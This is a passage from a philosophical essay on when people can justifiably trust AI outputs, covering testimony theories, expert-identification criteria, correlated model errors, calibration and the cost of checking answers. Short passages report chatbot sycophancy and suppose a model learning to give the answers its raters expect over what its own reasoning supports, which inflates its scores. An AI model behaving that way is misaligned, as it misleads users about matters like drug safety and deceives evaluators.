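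This justifies trusting an AI by default only if people understand what the program does. Appel and Haken could say, at least in principle, which case the computer was checking at any moment and how. Philosophers who build on Burge's account argue that neural networks are different because they learn from examples. If a network had learned to recognise which cases four colours can handle, and had made no mistakes in testing, its results on the 1,834 cases would be strong evidence for the theorem. But the mathematicians would be relying on its track record, because it would not have carried out their reasoning for them.

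So the mathematician who hears of a machine-checked proof can trust the checking program by default if people understand how it works, even when nobody understands the AI that wrote the proof. But the endoscopist's image reader and the patient's chatbot both learned from examples, so Burge's comparison with memory gives neither the endoscopist nor the patient a reason to trust these systems without first checking their track records.

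### Whether testing can supply the missing evidence

Coady's complaint that people can check too little for themselves seems less serious for AI. Testers can ask a chatbot thousands of questions about drugs and compare its replies with known answers, which a traveller could not do with a stranger in the street.

However, the patient only read about the test, perhaps in an announcement by the company that sells the chatbot, and so has to take someone's word for the result. The testers probably took the correct answers from reference works, so they relied on testimony too. Under the strict reductionist principle, the test gives the patient no positive reason to believe the chatbot, because that reason would ultimately rest on testimony.

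A reductionist could say that the patient has first-hand grounds for trusting published tests, perhaps because a car that did well in a fuel test turned out to be as economical as promised. But that is weak support for a claim about drug interactions. Alternatively, reductionists could let hearers use whatever they reasonably believe about a source, including what they learned from other people, which is how most of us choose a doctor. This makes reductionism much easier to satisfy, but it gives up trying to base all trust in testimony on one's own experience. The patient then needs to trust the testers, which may be an improvement, since testers can publish their questions for others to check.

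A test result also has to cover the right system and the right kind of question. Magnus points out that a chatbot's makers may change it between one conversation and the next. When it stops giving a notorious wrong answer, they may have improved it generally or fixed only that answer. Magnus takes this as a reason not to treat trust in chatbots as a purely empirical question. But part of the problem is that test results can be too general. The patient could learn a good deal from a recent score for this version on ordinary people's questions about drug combinations, though almost nothing from a score for "chatbots".

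DuVall thinks that even excellent scores would not be enough, because it matters how a source reaches its answers. He imagines two laboratories with equally accurate results. One does careful science, and the other lets a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers, make all its decisions. We would trust the careful laboratory more, but this may be because we expect the other one to start making mistakes. If the 8-ball kept giving correct answers to new questions for years, it would be sensible to conclude that its answers were not random. How a source works matters mainly because it helps us predict whether the source will keep being right.

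### Modest reasons and a reliable source

Some philosophers combine the two views. Fricker once proposed that adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told but young children do not. This solves the problem of the three-year-old, but an adult using a chatbot still needs positive reasons to believe it, as reductionism requires.

Lackey's hybrid view, which she calls dualism, divides the work between hearer and speaker. The hearer needs some positive reasons that do not rest on testimony, but they only have to be good enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. The speaker has to supply the rest by actually being reliable. DuVall lists six conditions that Lackey places on learning something from testimony:

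- The hearer believes the statement because of its content.
- The statement is reliable, or otherwise apt to lead to the truth.
- The hearer is a reliable recipient of testimony.
- The surroundings are suitable for receiving reliable testimony.
- The hearer has no undefeated defeaters.
- The hearer has appropriate positive reasons for accepting the statement.

The traveller can meet these conditions with a little general knowledge about people who live in cities, as long as the stranger does know the way. The person who finds the aliens' notebook can't meet them, having no positive reasons to believe what it says.

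The condition about surroundings rules out beliefs that are true only by luck. Lackey describes Marvin, who asks which city he is in. Alfred correctly tells him that it is Smithville, but anyone else there would have lied. Marvin has a true belief from a reliable speaker, but he doesn't seem to know where he is, because he was lucky to ask Alfred.

DuVall concludes that language models fail this condition, because studies have repeatedly found them unreliable on a wide range of topics. The studies he cites date from 2023 to 2025, and their results may not hold for later models. Elsewhere in the thesis, DuVall says his argument concerns language models as a kind, not any current model, so it should not depend on how particular models performed in those years. He also treats all topics together, while Lackey's condition lets us consider them separately. If a chatbot is poor at legal citations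 but nearly always right about common drug combinations, however the user words the question, a patient who asks about a common combination is not in the same position as someone in Smithville.

A drawback of the hybrid view is that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts about the source that the hearer cannot discover. Critics also suspect that hybrid views have some of the problems of the views they combine.

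### The patient's two medicines

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, and the patient has no reason to doubt it. If the patient installed the chatbot an hour ago and knows only that it writes well, reductionists will say the belief is unjustified. Lackey's view implies the same, because fluent writing gives little reason to expect accurate pharmacology. Anti-reductionists who think people have a presumptive right to believe every intelligible statement will say the belief is justified. Those who base that right on natural honesty or a rational source can deny that it extends to the chatbot.

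Now suppose the patient has used the same chatbot for a year. Its answers about tax, recipes and some simple health questions were right when the patient could check them. The patient has also read that it did well in a test on drug interactions. A strict local reductionist can count the answers the patient checked but not the published test, and will probably find the evidence too weak for a question about medicines. On Lackey's view, the year's experience may be enough to make relying on the chatbot not irrational, and the belief is then justified if the chatbot really is reliable on such questions.

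Finally, suppose that the company has just replaced the model with a cheaper one that is often wrong about drugs, but has kept the app's name and look. The patient has exactly the same evidence as before, and by luck the answer is still correct. Reductionists have to give the same verdict as before, and so do anti-reductionists who require only that there are no defeaters. On the hybrid view, the patient's belief is no longer justified. The patient has done nothing wrong, but a blameless person can still have a poorly supported belief. The hybrid view fits AI best, because it doesn't require patients to have tested the chatbot's knowledge of pharmacology and doesn't treat good prose as a reason to take a drug. But it leaves the patient depending on someone else to notice when the model gets worse.

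The three views agree once the patient has a reason for doubt. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists four that should make a user withhold or reconsider deference, even to a system with a good record:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

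If the leaflet in the box warns against the combination, a presumptive right to believe what one reads doesn't help the patient choose, because they can't believe both the leaflet and the chatbot. As Goldman notes about rival experts, the hearer then needs evidence about the sources themselves. If the patient has kidney disease and forgot to mention it, the chatbot's answer may be dangerous for them even if it is correct for most people. On any of the three views, the patient should stop relying on that answer and ask again, mentioning the kidney disease, or ring the pharmacist.

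## How a non-expert can judge whether an AI is reliable

When a chatbot and a leaflet disagree about two medicines, a patient who knows no pharmacology can still look for evidence about which source is more likely to be right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople may have about rival experts:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- agreement from other experts
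- appraisals by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and licences
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman was writing about people. A good argument is much weaker evidence of reliability when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person, but machines are easier to test.

### Arguments

Sometimes a layperson can follow an expert's argument and see that it works. Goldman thinks this is rare, because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that only people trained in the subject can tell whether they are true. But a layperson can also watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may also be a sign of knowledge, though he warns that well-coached witnesses can give them too.

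A person's ability to answer every objection is some evidence of expertise, because it usually takes years of study. A chatbot can produce a plausible answer to any objection within seconds, and it can defend a false claim as quickly as a true one. Users can see this by opening a new conversation and asking for the case against the answer they just received. If both cases sound equally convincing, how convincing they sound is no reason to believe either.

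Fluency may be a poor guide to human expertise as well. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Grundmann argues that a quack may do as well in a debate as a real expert. Laypeople would need to be experts themselves to judge whether the debaters' replies are correct. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

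A chatbot's argument is still useful when it includes something the user can look up. If the chatbot tells the patient that the leaflet for one medicine permits taking it with the other, the patient can read the leaflet. If the chatbot misquoted it, the patient has good reason to doubt the rest of the answer. An accurate quotation is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the chatbot may still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

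### Agreement

If the patient asks a second chatbot and gets the same answer, the agreement may reassure them without adding any evidence. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about whether it is true from finding that a thousand followers share it, because they would share it even if it were false.

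Goldman makes the point with likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The source is nine times as likely to say yes when the right answer is yes as when it is no. After it says yes, the odds that yes is correct are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If a second source is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1, or 98.8%. A blind follower would agree whether the first source was right or wrong, so its agreement leaves the odds at 9 to 1.

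Two sources may also be partly independent. In the table, the second source copies the first some of the time and otherwise works out its own answer with 90% accuracy.

| How often the second source copies | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 81% | 1% | 98.8% |
| Half the time | 85.5% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| Always | 90% | 10% | 90.0% |

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that an opinion can count as evidence even when it depends on someone else's. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate this with people who believe whatever a certain meteorologist forecasts. These people may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging meteorologists, perhaps because they know how this one's past forecasts turned out. Their agreement gives a newcomer a reason to think the meteorologist is reliable,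 which makes the forecast more credible.

Coady's reply works if the newcomer doesn't yet know how good the meteorologist is. In the table, the first source's accuracy is already known, so a follower's agreement adds no evidence. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, suggests asking whether one could have predicted the agreement. He imagines someone cheating in a logic exam who sees that Beth and Chad have written the same answer and Anna a different one. Chad's answer adds nothing to Beth's if he was certain to copy her whatever she wrote, but if he would have copied only someone he had found to be good at logic, his answer is some evidence that Beth is good at it.

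Barnett also describes millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, and one person, Dawn, who uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, each answer is about equally likely to be right, because the millions all used the same method. A million people who get the same answer from the same chatbot are in a similar position. Coady's point does make a chatbot's popularity some evidence that it is reliable, but mainly on subjects where its users could tell whether it was right.

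### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who decide autonomously from experts who have different perspectives. Two chatbots can work out their answers separately and still have much the same perspective, because their developers trained them on many of the same texts.

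*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

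Newer models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two replies to a prompt was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 would mean no relation, and 1 that they always erred together). Hossain and colleagues estimate that *n* correlated judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) independent ones, which is about 1.4 for these three models.

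In the copying example, the correlation between the two sources' errors equals the fraction of answers that the second copies from the first. With a correlation of 0.56, an answer they agree on would be about 93% likely to be right, compared with 90% for one source alone. The second source would disagree with only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 90% if the two were independent. These figures are rough, since choosing the better of two replies is a different task from answering a question about medicines. But they suggest that a second chatbot's agreement should raise the patient's confidence only a little. Its disagreement is more useful, because if two equally accurate sources give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be wrong, and the patient should ask someone else.

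Asking many models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user would have had no way to tell which one.

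How much two models' errors overlap varies a great deal from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models on difficult science questions. Of the questions that at least one model in the pair got wrong, one pair gave the same wrong answer to 46.5%, and another pair to only 2.1%. According to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in its comparison, had a correlation of just 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so a user can't assume from two models' quality whether they will make the same errors.

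Mixing very different models can help a little. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small models that anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the group from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But a less varied group of just GPT, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3%.

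A person may be a better source of independent evidence than a second chatbot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Those models are now old, but a pharmacist who looks up the two medicines in a reference work is still likely to make different mistakes from a chatbot. If the pharmacist just asks the same chatbot, the patient gets no independent evidence.

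### Appraisals

Most patients never test their doctor's knowledge, and rely on a medical school and a licensing body to have tested it. Goldman treats such credentials as a kind of agreement among experts, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the facts and methods the examiners accept.

A non-expert can look at an AI system's scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and at reports by outside evaluators. A benchmark's answer key is sometimes wrong, which makes the score less accurate, and the score may not carry over to other questions. The three models that Hossain and colleagues tested averaged 92% accuracy on one set of comparisons but only 71% on another, drawn from a dataset about safety.

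Exam results are also weaker evidence of a model's knowledge than of a person's. A pharmacist who passes an exam on drug interactions has probably learned a good deal that the exam didn't cover, because it's hard for a person to pass otherwise. A model may pass because its training text included the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found signs of this problem in its forecasting questions, where some models predicted outcomes with near certainty. Its conclusions about shared errors held up on the 414 of 568 questions that seemed free of the problem.

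Evaluators increasingly use one model to mark another's answers, and shared errors also distort these scores. Kim and colleagues compared models' marks with the correct answers. Each marking model scored less accurate models too high, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and scored more accurate models too low, because it marked them wrong on questions that it had got wrong itself. Some inflated the scores of models from their own company especially. So it matters whether the answer key came from people who knew the subject or from another model.

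A good appraisal can also go out of date. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. Duesberg's credentials were genuine, but they reflected his earlier work. Similarly, a score from an earlier version of a chatbot may not reflect how reliable the current version is.

### Interests, flattery and honesty

People trust an expert less if the expert gains from a particular answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. This difference could arise without anyone lying, perhaps because the companies chose to study their most promising drugs or the researchers gave the drugs the benefit of the doubt.

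A chatbot's developer wants customers to come back. It has little reason to want false answers about common medicines, which would be bad for business if people noticed, but it does have a reason to make the chatbot pleasant. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

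A chatbot that flatters its users agrees with them whether or not they are right. Suppose a patient asks about two medicines, "These two are fine together, aren't they?" If the chatbot would say yes even if they were dangerous, its answer adds nothing to what the patient already believed. The patient can test for this by asking in a new conversation whether the two medicines are dangerous together, in a tone that expects them to be. If the chatbot's verdict changes with the tone, neither answer is good evidence. If it stays the same, the chatbot isn't just repeating the patient's opinion, though it may still be wrong.

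Training could also affect a model's honesty in ways its developer didn't intend. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers are sometimes wrong, and the model learns to give the answer they expect instead of the one its own reasoning supports. It will then do well on their tests even where they are wrong, so its score will overstate how often it is right.

### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence laypeople can get. Laypeople can check some of an expert's past claims even if they couldn't have judged them when they were made. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a car owner who doesn't know how to repair an engine can tell whether it starts after a mechanic has worked on it. A mechanic who succeeds repeatedly is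 unlikely to be guessing, because there are so many wrong things to try.

Chatbot users can check some answers in this way. They can see whether a recipe or a fix for a frozen computer works. But Levy points out that good new brake pads don't show that the old ones needed replacing. If the chatbot wrongly tells the patient to avoid a safe combination, the patient will probably never find out. Similarly, pathology reports show the endoscopist how often the image reader's boxes contained polyps, but not how many polyps it missed.

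Levy also says he can easily tell when ChatGPT is working as designed, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all when it breaks down. This works for breakdowns, but a well-written wrong answer looks just like a right one. Grundmann adds that track records of predictions help mainly in fields that make them, such as astrophysics and chemistry, and much less in history or mathematics.

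Users also tend to check too few answers to judge reliability. If the patient checks 20 of the chatbot's answers, a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time still has about a 12% chance of getting them all right. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%, the patient would need about 300 correct answers in a row, all on similar questions. Testers can collect that many in an afternoon. They should, because even the best model in the test on Colombian law got nearly one question in ten wrong.

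Users also can't tell from an error rate which answers to doubt. For that they need the chatbot's stated confidence to match its accuracy, which is called calibration. Testers can measure it by gathering all the answers a chatbot gave with 80% confidence and seeing whether about 80% were true. But calibration alone is not enough. Suppose two chatbots each get 900 of 1,000 answers right. One gives every answer with 90% confidence. The other gives 800 answers with 99% confidence and 200 with 54% confidence, and is right that often in each group. Both are perfectly calibrated, but users of the second chatbot could find 92 of its 100 mistakes by checking only the 200 doubtful answers, while users of the first would have to check nearly all its answers to find as many.

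Many tests don't show this difference because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will score at least as well on such a test as one that admits ignorance, even though the patient would be safer with the second model.

Even complete and accurate track records can mislead a community. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who were trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round and could see how well the others had predicted past tosses. When the scientists based their beliefs partly on those of the best predictors, they were less accurate than when they worked alone, and worse at recognising who was most accurate. Some had good early records through luck, and the others moved towards their opinions. After that, everyone's predictions were so similar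 that the records barely showed who was more accurate.

Accuracy improved greatly when the simulated scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped a little. The simulation leaves out much of what real scientists do, and Huang was not modelling people who use chatbots. But something similar could happen if developers trained their models on the answers of whichever model took an early lead. The other models would pick up its mistakes, and comparing the models would no longer reveal them.

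### Whether novices can use this evidence

Levy argues that laypeople can't use Goldman's evidence to settle a serious dispute, because they would need expertise to use it well. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but sceptics attribute the agreement to groupthink. To answer them, a layperson would have to know how far scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. The sceptics also say that scientists depend on grants and that the temperature records are unreliable. Levy thinks a layperson who is really unsure can't show that the sceptics are wrong, but doesn't agree with them. Watson (2025) also argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree.

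According to Levy, people use these criteria to extend trust that they already have. Someone who trusts a university comes to trust its professors, and then the people its professors recommend. Someone who starts by trusting a bad source can come to trust more bad sources in the same way. Judging an AI depends on existing trust in much the same way. To know how much weight to give the agreement of two chatbots, the patient would need to know how often they make the same mistakes about medicines, and would have to trust whoever measured it.

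Goldman replies that laypeople can verify a few experts directly from their track records. Those experts can then train others and vouch for them, which gives laypeople a basis for trusting the others too. Grundmann thinks that laypeople can rarely verify even a few experts, but that they can rely on science to select competent people, because they know that it trains its members and rewards them for finding each other's mistakes. They should stop relying on it if they learn that it no longer works this way, as happened in Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko. This reply helps less with chatbots, because companies do most of the selecting and also have to consider cost and popularity.

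Levy's objection is strongest for long-running disputes with well-qualified people on both sides. He accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable sources in easier cases. Most questions about common medicines are easier cases because pharmacists agree on the answers, so a patient who doubts a chatbot can ask almost any pharmacist.

Levy would rather improve the signs people rely on than teach them to be better judges. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, governments and trade associations found other ways to vouch for goods, and he thinks we need something similar for information. Marchal and colleagues want trust in AI to rest on properties people can verify, including demonstrated competence. A chatbot could, for example, display its current version's error rate on questions about medicines, measured by testers the developer does not pay.

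## Reliability, base rates and the cost of checking

If a chatbot displayed its error rate, a patient would know how often its answers about medicines are wrong. The patient's confidence in a particular answer should also depend on how likely that answer was to be true before the chatbot gave it. Whether to ring a pharmacist anyway depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Bayes' rule and the endoscopist

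Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim in the light of new evidence. For the endoscopist, the claim is that a site on the bowel wall is a lesion, such as a polyp, and the evidence is that the image reader has drawn a box around it:

P(lesion | box) = P(box | lesion) × P(lesion) / P(box)

The vertical bar means "given". P(lesion) is the base rate, the share of such sites that are lesions, and P(box) is the share of all sites that get a box.

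Suppose an AI checking endoscopy images draws a box around 90% of lesions and 10% of healthy sites. If 1% of sites are lesions, 1,000 sites include 10 lesions and 990 healthy sites. The AI boxes 9 of the lesions and 99 of the healthy sites, so only 9 of its 108 boxes, or 8%, contain a lesion. Now suppose the endoscopist is looking at raised, discoloured patches, 30% of which are lesions. Out of 1,000 patches, the AI boxes 270 of the 300 lesions and 70 of the 700 healthy patches, so 79% of its boxes contain a lesion. In both cases, a box multiplies the odds of a lesion by nine, but the odds start at 1 to 99 in the first case and 3 to 7 in the second.

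The base rate also matters when there is no box. An ordinary site without a box has about a 0.1% chance of being a lesion, but a suspicious patch without one has a 4.5% chance, which may justify a second look. These figures assume the reader is equally accurate on both kinds of site. If it wrongly boxes healthy tissue more often when the tissue looks suspicious, the 79% figure is too high.

Real base rates depend on what one counts. In *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems*, 45 of 101 examinations showed at least one polyp, but polyps appeared in only 8.6% of the video frames. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which an image reader found all 118 polyps in 111 examinations, but also gave about 101 false alarms per examination. If each polyp set off one alarm, about 1% of alarms were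 for a polyp.

The figure for individual frames is very different. The same reader boxed polyps in 48% of the frames that showed them, and *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* found that readers wrongly boxed 3.2% of frames on average. With the 8.6% base rate, this implies that about 58% of boxed frames would contain a polyp, though the estimate is rough because the numbers come from different studies and programs. The two results are compatible because most false alarms lasted one or two frames, while a polyp can stay in view much longer. A box that persists is therefore much better evidence than one that flickers. But ignoring every box that lasted less than a few frames would have missed some polyps, especially flat ones. Definitions of a false positive also vary (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021, *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives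 in Colonoscopy*), so an endoscopist needs to know which one a manufacturer used.

A single figure for accuracy can also mislead the patient. If 2% of the combinations people ask about are dangerous, a chatbot that calls every combination safe will be right 98% of the time. The patient needs to know how often a chatbot warns about dangerous combinations and how often it warns about safe ones.

The base rate matters least to the mathematician, because a good proof-checking program almost never accepts an invalid proof. Even a theorem that seemed unlikely is almost certainly true once its proof passes, provided the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

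### Adopting an expert's probability

Many AI systems can state how confident they are. If a chatbot gives 80% as the probability that two medicines are safe together, the simplest policy is to be 80% confident too. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes treating a weather forecaster this way. If her probability for rain is 60%, his is also 60%. A person treats a source as an expert on a subject if, for any claim *q* about it,

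P(*q* | the expert's probability for *q* is *x*) = *x*

where P is the person's own probability. This is the expert principle.

Anyone who follows the principle must expect the source to be calibrated. Suppose that only 70% of the claims a chatbot makes with 80% confidence are true. Someone who knows this and nothing else about one of those claims should be 70% confident in it, which violates the principle. Anyone who adopts the chatbot's 80% without knowing this will be overconfident. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* suggests that calibration can't usefully be defined independently of the person taking the advice. That seems right, because two patients can know different things about the same chatbot and the same pair of drugs.

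Elga thinks the principle applies only in highly idealised cases. He would not adopt the forecaster's probability if she were drunk, if she predicted a rain of eggplants, or if he had been secretly seeding the clouds. In the last case, he should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Similarly, a patient who tells the chatbot about their kidney disease is asking for a probability that takes the disease into account.

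### Total Trust

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the principle also fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose an expert is only 70% sure that its probabilities are the ones to rely on. A person who supposes that they are will be 100% sure of it under that supposition, and so can't match the expert's 70%. But a person can surely defer to an expert who has doubts.

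Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker condition called Total Trust. The forum post *local trust* illustrates it with Alice, who forecasts rain with 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% confidence. Her neighbour starts out 40% confident of rain. If he learns that Alice is exactly 75% confident, he becomes 70% confident, because he thinks she is slightly overconfident at that level. If he learns only that she is *at least* 75% confident, he becomes 75% confident.

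These numbers are consistent if, for example, Alice is at least 75% confident of rain on 60 days. On 10 of them she is certain, and it always rains. On the other 50 she is exactly 75% confident, and it rains on 35. So it rains on 70% of the days when she is exactly 75% confident, but on 75% of the days (45 of 60) when she is at least 75% confident.

The neighbour violates the expert principle but would still gain by letting Alice decide for him. Suppose that each day someone offers him a bet that pays $28 if it rains and costs him $72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. At 40%, he would always refuse and win nothing. Alice would accept on all 60 days, win 45 times and lose 15 times, and leave him $180 better off. If he could hear her forecast before deciding, he would accept only on the 10 days when she was certain, and make $280.

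In general, a person totally trusts an expert if, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

E(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*

where E is the person's own estimate. Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to preferring, for any decision, to let the expert's probabilities decide instead of one's own. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure, a result that Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, proves in another way. People can also restrict Total Trust to one subject, as the neighbour does with rain. The link with accuracy still holds then, but Dorst and colleagues left the link with decisions as a conjecture.

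A source can be somewhat miscalibrated and still deserve Total Trust, but not if its high-confidence claims, taken together, are overconfident. If the claims a chatbot makes with at least 90% confidence are true only 80% of the time, someone who knows this does not totally trust it.

AI systems have often been overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that 11 models gave an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. Users can't correct for this by subtracting nine points, because the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When asked to predict a person's age at death to within a year, the models gave an average confidence of 34%, but the true probability was about 10%.

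ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models on the squared gap between their confidence and the outcome. Five did worse than someone who guessed at random among the four options and always gave 25% confidence. The worst was one of Google's newest models in the test. These scores reward accuracy as well as calibration, and both studies used models that now have newer successors. But they give users a reason to look for calibration results on the model they are using, and not to assume that a newer or more accurate model is better calibrated.

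### When checking pays

A person can be unsure of an answer and still have no good reason to check it, because checking takes time or money. Checking pays when

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose acting on a wrong answer from a chatbot would cost a patient $5,000 in treatment and lost wages. A pharmacist charges $50 to review the medicines and catches 80% of errors. If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, the review saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80 on average, so it is worth paying for. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, the review saves only $40, so the patient does better without it. The review breaks even when the chatbot is right 98.75% of the time.

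A cheaper check is worth making even when the chatbot is much more reliable. If a phone call would catch the same errors and take only $2 worth of the patient's time, it would be worth making unless the chatbot were right more than 99.95% of the time.

The rule assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss, that the check never rejects a correct answer, and that the result could change what the patient does. Doctors have a similar rule for diagnostic tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one. Similarly, if a chatbot's answer is very likely wrong, discarding it may be better than paying someone to check it.

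People can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker looking for an error in an AI's draft. The chance of finding the error within *V* minutes, if there is one, is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. The worker is less likely to find an error with each extra minute, and should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute later. This happens when the chance that an error remains has fallen to κ / (*c* − *R*), where *c* is the time lost if an error is missed and *R* is the time needed to fix one found during checking.

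With κ at 5 minutes, *c* at 600 and *R* at 10, the worker should stop checking when the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes per draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and about 4 minutes if 2% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI therefore saves the worker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, when the worker stops checking altogether.

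Lijo's model also implies that trusting an AI too much is worse than trusting it too little. When errors are common enough, a worker who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, including losses from missed errors. One who thinks they are ten times more common loses 7 minutes. In an experiment, Lijo told AI reviewers that drafts contained errors ten times less often than they did. The reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when they had the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts rather than none. People may behave differently.

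The chance of catching an error also varies. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters using boxes drawn by a mock AI. As the boxes became more accurate, people became worse at noticing when one surrounded the wrong letter. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one condition of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), 10% of images contained a target, and people missed more than half of the targets.

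A recent failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent dealt with 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. These samples are small, but if declining care cut the pharmacist's catch rate from 80% to 50%, the $50 review would only just break even at 98% reliability.

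### Rare disasters, uneven topics and old figures

The rule uses the average loss, and rare disasters can make up most of that average. Suppose that one in every hundred of the chatbot's errors costs $1 million instead of $5,000. The average loss per error is then about $15,000, and the $50 review saves about $120 even at 99% reliability. A patient may never have heard of such a case, and a test with a few hundred questions probably won't include one. Some losses are also irreversible. Money saved by skipping checks on other questions can't make up for a patient's death, so it can be reasonable to pay more for a check than the average loss would justify.

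Error rates also vary by topic. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services. The models made no errors when copying fixed details out of fund documents, but were right only 80% of the time when checking whether accounts added up. One model was right 93% of the time overall but only 32% on the accounts. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* found similar differences in drug information. ChatGPT answered every question about side effects correctly, but all three chatbots did poorly on children's medicines and herbal supplements. The study asked only four questions per topic, so its error rates are imprecise.

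A patient who relies on a chatbot's average accuracy can skip the checks that matter most. Suppose a wrong answer costs $4,000 and a check costs $50. The chatbot is right 99% of the time overall, but 99.9% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and only 91% on the rest. Checking every answer would cost more than it saved, but each check on the difficult tenth would save about $360 on average, before the cost of the check.

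Stated confidence can help people decide which answers to check. When the output of Ahuja's models included no stated confidence, a reviewer had to check all of it to keep errors within 1%. When it included stated confidence and cited sources, the reviewer could check just 49% of it and stay within that limit in 17 of 20 cases. On summaries of real financial filings, though, stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

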